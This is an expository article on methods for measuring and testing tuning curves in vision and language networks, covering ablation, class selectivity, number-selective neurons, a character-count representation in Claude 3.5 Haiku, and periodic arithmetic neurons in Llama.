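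The match applies only to the stimuli in the comparison. Two units could respond alike to clean curves but differently to fur, or to a curve with contrasting colours on its two sides. Comparing them on photographs would test this. The experimenter can also replace the learned units in the original network with the hand-written ones. If accuracy stays the same, the replacements preserve what the later layers need.

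### Silencing selective units

Ablation tests whether a network relies on a unit by removing the unit's signal and measuring how performance changes. The simplest method is to set the unit's output to zero, but this can cause damage unrelated to the information the unit carries. If a unit's output is usually between 9 and 11, later layers may never have received a zero from it. Setting the output to its average of 10 removes the information while keeping the output in its usual range.

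Many experiments have tested class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit favours one category of image. If a is the unit's average response to its best category and b is its average response to all the others, its selectivity index is (a − b)/(a + b). A unit with an average response of 6 to dogs and 2 to everything else scores 0.5.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found that this selectivity index was a poor guide to how much a unit mattered. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, silencing the more selective channels tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and importance. This relationship came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that silencing a single neuron usually had little effect on accuracy.

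The network may use a unit even if silencing it has little effect. If two units carry the same signal and the next layer uses whichever is larger, silencing either one changes nothing, but silencing both removes the signal. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mentions an experiment in which silencing several units at once suggested that selectivity does help. It also cites Ukita (2018), in which silencing units with high orientation selectivity harmed accuracy more than silencing those with low selectivity. The results for class selectivity may therefore not apply to tuning in general. A curve detector can be sharply tuned to orientation but have low class selectivity, because clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves.

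Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because the network has already learned to use the units it has. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized class selectivity. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks they tested. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction for people trying to understand a network.

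Later results show that whether class selectivity helps a network depends on when and how the experimenter measures performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters during the first stages of training, even if the finished network can do without it. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selective ones were more robust to natural disturbances to the image.

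The choice of task also matters when testing number-selective units. Nasr and Nieder trained a classifier to read the number of dots from these units, then silenced all the units that preferred zero. The classifier became worse at recognizing empty images, but silencing the same number of randomly chosen units with other preferences did not have this effect. The control is good, but because they trained the classifier on these units, the experiment shows that the units carry useful information about zero, not that the network uses it to recognize objects. Silencing the zero-preferring units and measuring the network's accuracy on photographs would test whether it does.

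Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, asked whether number-selective units in a network trained on objects become the basis for learning number. They trained the network to classify one to nine dots, which it did with 99.6% accuracy. In the last layer, only 2.9% of the units that had been selective before this training kept their preferred number. Another 17% switched to a different number, and 80% were no longer selective. Silencing the units that kept their preference did not reduce accuracy, while silencing all the others reduced it greatly. The second group was much larger, so this doesn't show that a persistent unit matters less than any other. But the trained network did not depend on the original number detectors.

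If number is spread across many units, silencing a direction in activity space is more informative than silencing a neuron. Cho and colleagues found the directions V in which a layer's activity varied with one quantity, and removed them with

x_ablated = x − VVᵀ(x − μ)

where x is the activity and μ is its average. Subtracting μ first means that only the variation around the average disappears. They then measured how much worse a fixed readout became at estimating the other quantity, with the removal of random directions as a control. When they altered the activity to make the directions for number and proportion more distinct, removing one did less damage to the other, although a newly trained readout was about as accurate as before. A readout can therefore estimate number accurately from activity in which number and proportion are still entangled.

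Ablation is easy to overinterpret even when it has a clear effect, as the microprocessor shows. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others stopped none. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Someone who tested only Donkey Kong might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", although it performs a simple operation that the other games happened not to use.

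In brains, too, an experiment can show that neurons are needed for a task without showing what they represent. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes an experiment in which inactivating number-sensitive neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex stopped the animals from responding to number. But in recordings from human parietal cortex, the neurons' preferred number changed with the size of the items, so they may represent a mixture of number and size.

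### Which conclusion each check supports

A check can fail even when the tuning is real. The table lists the conclusion a pass supports and the most likely explanations for a failure.

| Check | A pass supports | A failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks lack the tuning | Training produced the tuning | The design and stimuli are enough to produce it, or a confound is |
| The method gives the right answer on a known system | The method can detect this property in similar systems | The method finds tuning where there is none, or misses it |
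| Units keep their preference on new images | The preference is not a product of selection, and extends to those images | The peak was chance, or the preference holds only for the first kind of image |
| The weights predict the curve | The known inputs explain the tuning | Some inputs are missing or misunderstood |
| A hand-written unit has the same curve | The proposed mechanism is sufficient | The description is wrong or incomplete |
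| Silencing the unit does more damage than silencing random units | The network relies on the unit for the tested task | Other units carry the same signal, or the task doesn't need it |

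## Tuning curves for language models

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To measure a tuning curve, the experimenter replaces the grating with a template, a piece of text in which only one quantity changes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used "The number is n", with n running from 1 to 40, and recorded each MLP neuron's response at the number. Other researchers vary a date or a token's position in a line.

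### Every value is a different token

Gratings 5° apart look almost alike, so even an untrained unit responds to them similarly and has a smooth tuning curve. "17" and "18" can be separate tokens, each with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input indicates that they are close in value. A smooth curve across numbers is therefore better evidence of learning than a smooth curve across orientations. But a unit may respond to a particular token rather than a quantity, and testing finer steps can't distinguish the two, because "17.5" is a different string of tokens.

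Models also split numbers into tokens differently. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Llama-3-8B has a single token for 25 of them, while Mistral-7B splits every number into single digits. In Mistral, 17, 27 and 37 therefore end in the same token, and a unit recorded at that token may respond to them similarly because of the final 7.

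The written form also changes abruptly between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tests whether these boundaries distort a model's number representations. Cacioli measured the distance between the models' activity for each pair of numbers. Digit count had a clear effect, but it explained only 8–15% of the variation in distance, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm of the numbers' size.

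In six million integers from web text, Cacioli found that the frequency of an integer n fell roughly as n^(−0.77), which makes 10 about 35 times as common as 1,000. A neuron that responds to token frequency can therefore appear to be tuned to number. If frequency followed this formula exactly, the response of a neuron that depended only on the logarithm of a token's frequency would have a correlation of −0.91 with the numbers from 1 to 40.

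As a control, Cacioli used 26 nouns that matched the numbers in frequency. The models' activity arranged the nouns by meaning and hardly at all by frequency, so frequency alone is unlikely to explain the arrangement of the numbers. The same nouns would make a good control for a single neuron. If the neuron responds less to rarer nouns, as it does to rarer numbers, it probably tracks frequency.

To find neurons that respond to years rather than to numbers in general, *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models the years from 1525 to 2524 as "Year: x-x-x-x" and the same digits as "Number: x-x-x-x". Typically, 0.67–1.71% of neurons responded much more strongly after "Year" than after "Number" for at least 95% of the values. In the larger models, the average response of the top 1,000 of these neurons was lowest near the present and rose with the logarithm of the distance from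 it. In one layer of Qwen2.5-72B, this logarithm explained 76% of the variation in the average response for past years.

The average could have this shape even if no single neuron does. If half the neurons fell steadily to zero by 2025 and stayed there, while the other half stayed at zero until 2025 and then rose, the average would have a trough at 2025. The trough could also reflect how often each year appears in the training text, where recent years are probably the most common. Subtracting each neuron's "Number" curve from its "Year" curve would be a partial check, because it would remove any response to the digits themselves. Li and colleagues used the "Number" condition only to choose neurons.

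### Position in a line

Most of these problems disappear when no token states the quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a series of tokens of varying length with no character counts attached.

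The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, breaking lines only between words. The same word can then fall at many different character counts, so averaging over a lot of text removes most of the effect of token identity.

Gurnee and colleagues studied 10 million features from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They averaged each feature's activity at each character count and found ten features with smooth curves that varied strongly with count. Each responded over a limited range of counts, and the ranges were wider for features that responded later in the line. They compare these features to curve detectors and to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The widening resembles the way brains represent number, with less precision for larger quantities.

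Errors in the model's count may account for some of the curves' width. Readouts trained to recover the count from an early layer were typically off by about five characters. If a feature has a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 5 around the model's estimate, and the estimate has errors of the same size, the measured curve will have a standard deviation of about 7. If the errors grow along the line, the measured curves will widen even if the features' tuning to the estimate stays the same.

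Count also depends on line width in these stimuli. A count of 120 can occur at only seven of the 28 widths, so a feature tuned to wide lines would appear to prefer high counts. When Gurnee and colleagues varied both properties, they found three features that a plot against count alone would not separate. All three were active over about the same range, 20–45 characters, but one responded at every width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

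The ten curves don't seem to depend much on the size of the crosscoder. Three crosscoders of different sizes produced similar curves. This is evidence that a larger crosscoder doesn't simply divide the range into finer slices, as Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders did with a circle.

### From overlapping curves to a curved path

At most counts, two neighbouring features are active. As in a sparse autoencoder, the sum of the features' directions, weighted by their activity, approximates the part of the layer's activity that represents the count:

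x(c) ≈ Σ f_i(c) d_i

Here f_i(c) is the tuning curve of feature i at count c, and d_i is its direction. If two features have perpendicular directions, and their activities change from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and 0.7 and then to 0 and 1 as the count increases, the sum of f_i(c) d_i moves along a quarter of a circle. On a straight line between the same endpoints, the middle values would be 0.5 and 0.5. As the next feature's activity rises, the path bends towards that feature's direction, so ten overlapping tuning curves can describe one continuous path.

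To look for the path without using the features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer's activity at each of 150 counts. Six dimensions held 95% of the variation between these averages, and in the first three the path looked like a helix. The reconstruction from ten features followed the path closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

The path is curved even though a weighted sum of the layer's activity explained 98.5% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985). That result alone might have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line. A line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish, whereas a curve can separate neighbouring counts without such large differences in activity.

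The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the model represents a count i as (cos αi, sin αi) and a width k as (cos αk, sin αk). Rotating the count's point by an angle αm and taking the dot product with the width's point gives

cos(α(k − i − m))

This is largest when k − i = m, so a large value indicates that m characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count and width were single numbers, their product would keep growing as the line filled up, without peaking near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, that perform roughly this rotation. Several heads work together with different values of m. One head alone gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others resolved the ambiguity.

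Fitting 150 counts into six dimensions adds small extra bumps to tuning curves. The researchers trained a separate readout to recognize each count. Each readout's response peaked at its own count, fell on either side, and rose slightly again farther away, a pattern they call ringing. It happens because a narrow peak built from only a few waves has ripples around it, so a small second bump in a tuning curve does not necessarily indicate a second preferred value.

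### Changing the model's count

To test whether the model uses this path, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contained it. Prediction errors increased substantially only where the next token should have been a line break. As a control, they also removed the same number of random dimensions.

The researchers also tried to change the count without removing it. In a prompt with 50-character lines, the last line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The word needed ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop, so the model predicted a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the true count and added the average for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the path was enough to change the prediction.

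This is strong evidence that the model uses the count, since the new values are ones it normally produces. It is weaker evidence about the ten features, since the intervention changed the whole path at once. To test whether the features are useful parts of the mechanism, one could silence a single feature and check whether line breaks go wrong only within its range.

The count also depends on what the line contains. Inserting the characters "@@" disrupted the prediction even though the line stayed the same length. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where counting may need to restart. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@". Of 180 two-character insertions, most had a moderate effect, but a few, mostly from code, had a large one. A tuning curve averaged over ordinary prose would not reveal these exceptions.

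### How the selection rule shapes number neurons

Wu and colleagues searched for number neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, from five developers. In each model, they chose the neuron whose response had the strongest linear correlation with n for some of the numbers, then calculated that neuron's correlation for the rest. Over five random splits, the held-out correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98 in every model.

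Testing on held-out numbers doesn't exclude neurons that track frequency, because a correlation of 0.91 from frequency alone would carry over to those numbers.

Ranking neurons this way identified only those whose responses steadily rise or fall with n. The table shows why. It gives the R² of the best-fitting straight line and quadratic curve for invented responses to the numbers 1 to 7.

| Neuron | Responses to 1–7 | Linear R² | Quadratic R² |
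|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Late peak | 0, 9, 16, 21, 24, 25, 24 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Central peak | 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow peak | 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Odd numbers | 9, 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

A linear correlation ranks the neuron with the central peak last, even though its response is perfectly regular, because the rise and fall cancel. A quadratic fit, a + bn + cn², can follow both the rise and the fall, so it ranks this neuron first.

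Wu and colleagues therefore selected the 30 neurons in each model with the best quadratic fit on held-out numbers. They called a neuron bell-shaped if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line and the curve peaked between 5 and 36. The share of bell-shaped neurons in the top 30 ranged from 0% in most of the Qwen models to 40% in Mistral-Small-24B and 43% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with none in any model under linear selection. Every model had hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons among all its well-tuned ones.

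Part of this contrast follows from the threshold. R² can't exceed 1, so a quadratic can improve on the linear fit by 0.15 only if the linear R² is below 0.85, and a neuron can therefore count as bell-shaped only if its correlation is weaker than 0.92. The late peak in the table passes narrowly, with an improvement of 0.16, so a little noise could put it in the other group. The evidence that peaked neurons exist is therefore stronger than the estimate of their exact share.

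The quadratic rule has its own bias towards broad peaks. It explains only 22% of the response of the neuron that detects exactly 4, and even less of the response of the neuron that detects odd numbers. Wu and colleagues fitted their curves using a split between even and odd numbers, which makes an odd-number detector especially hard to find. A rule that assumes no particular shape could compare each neuron's curves across several sentence templates and keep the neurons whose curves agree.

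Wu and colleagues also derive a reason to expect rising curves. If a model must represent n by a single value φ(n) within a fixed range, and telling neighbouring numbers apart matters in proportion to their frequency p(n), the best use of the range is to make φ′(n) proportional to p(n), so that φ changes fastest where numbers are most common. If p(n) falls as 1/n, φ(n) rises as log n. Cacioli found distances that fit a logarithm better than a straight line in every layer tested in the second half of the Llama and Mistral models. But the derivation applies only when a single value represents n. A layer that uses several dimensions can place numbers along a curved path, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, and neurons that read from different parts of that path can have peaked tuning curves.

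### From "17" to "seventeen"

A neuron that peaks at 17 might respond to the token "17" and similar tokens, or to the quantity itself. Wu and colleagues tested neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves on the same numbers written as words, then calculated the correlation between each neuron's curves for digits and words. The average was 0.59–0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.30–0.51 for random neurons. In one Llama-3.1-8B neuron that peaked near 18, the correlation was 0.96. The Qwen models ranged from 0.01 to 0.64.

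The tuning therefore doesn't depend entirely on digits, but the evidence for tuning to quantity is weaker than it appears from the averages. Wu and colleagues chose the neurons with bell-shaped curves for their regularity and the random neurons without regard to it, so noise may have lowered the random neurons' correlations more. A fairer comparison would use other neurons with equally regular curves. Frequency could again explain the tuning, because small numbers are common both as digits and as words. It could also help explain why random neurons have correlations as high as 0.51.

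A correlation of 0.65 also leaves more than half of the variation in one curve unexplained by the other. The difference may come from the tokens, since "twenty-one" ends like "thirty-one", or from other things the neurons respond to. Wu and colleagues suggest testing quantities without number symbols. One way to do this in text is to list n nouns, although the number of tokens would also increase with n. Peaked tuning can arise without symbols. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) reports it in a network trained to count objects through a robot's camera and arm movements.

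A whole layer can represent a number's size more consistently across formats than its individual neurons do. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear readout from Mistral-7B predicted the logarithm of numbers written in both decimal and scientific notation with an R² above 0.998. On numbers from scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51, perhaps because those numbers play many roles, such as dates and measurements.

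Language models handle changes in the unit of measurement less well than changes in notation. Cacioli found that the models' activity was more similar for different durations in the same unit, such as two different numbers of minutes, than for equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. Llama and Mistral also performed at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units. A neuron's tuning to "minutes" may therefore not apply to "seconds", so an experimenter should test both before describing the neuron as tuned to time.

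The layer with the clearest tuning may not be the one that matters most for a task. In Llama, Cacioli shifted activity along the direction that best predicted a number's size and measured the effect on the model's comparisons of quantities. This had about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction in an early layer, but only 1.2 times in the later layer where activity matched the logarithm best. The later layer may still use size in a way that a shift along one direction can't reveal.

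### Periodic tuning

The odd-number neuron in the table has a counterpart in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave the model sums such as "6+8=" and questions such as which month is six months after August. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, whose responses rose and fell repeatedly as the sum increased, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One of the two period-2 neurons responds when one number is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd.

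The periods stayed the same for months, weekdays and hours, although a year has 12 months and a week has seven days. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and later layers turn 14 into February.

Each period narrows down the answer. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 4 and 14, but neurons with longer periods indicate the approximate size of the sum, and those with short periods separate neighbouring sums. When Feucht and colleagues silenced just the two period-2 neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

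Silencing all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%. Most of that smaller loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

A neuron whose tuning curve is periodic in the sum may still respond to some pairs of inputs with a given sum and not to others. Each neuron in this layer multiplies two signals. In one period-5 neuron, one signal is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of added hours is one more than a multiple of five. By that description, it should respond to six hours after 15:00 but not to eight hours after 13:00, although both add up to 21. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one signal depended on the starting value and the other on the amount added in this way, for hours, months or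 weekdays. Feucht and colleagues plotted the response on a grid of the two inputs, which reveals this pattern. Averaging over all pairs with the same sum would hide it.

Experimenters can easily miss periodic tuning by choosing the wrong numbers. Cacioli's test numbers above 20 were all multiples of 10, so a neuron with a period of 2, 5 or 10 would respond identically to all of them. Testing every whole number over at least two full periods avoids this problem, which also arises when a grating is too fine for the pixel grid.

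Periodic tuning curves can also result from how often numbers appear in text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed the vectors that language models use to represent the tokens 0 to 999. They found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and the same periods in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. Round numbers are especially common, so a unit that responded only to frequency would respond more strongly at every multiple of 10.

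Such a cycle need not be useful for arithmetic. If a unit's response averages 1 for numbers ending in 0 and 0 for the rest, but varies by 10 within each group, the cycle can be detected by averaging over enough numbers, but a single response gives almost no information about the last digit. Fu and colleagues found this in an LSTM, an older kind of language model. Its cycles were stronger than those of a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear readout could recover the last digit only from the transformer. When they trained another transformer on text whose numbers had been replaced by random draws with the same frequencies, the cycles remained but the readout fell to chance.

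Token frequency is a less likely explanation for the neurons in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues recorded them at the equals sign that ends every addition prompt, so the token stays the same while the sum changes. The damage from silencing the neurons is further evidence that the model uses them to add. However, the result comes from one model, and the shared cycles that Fu and colleagues found don't show that other models add with similar neurons.
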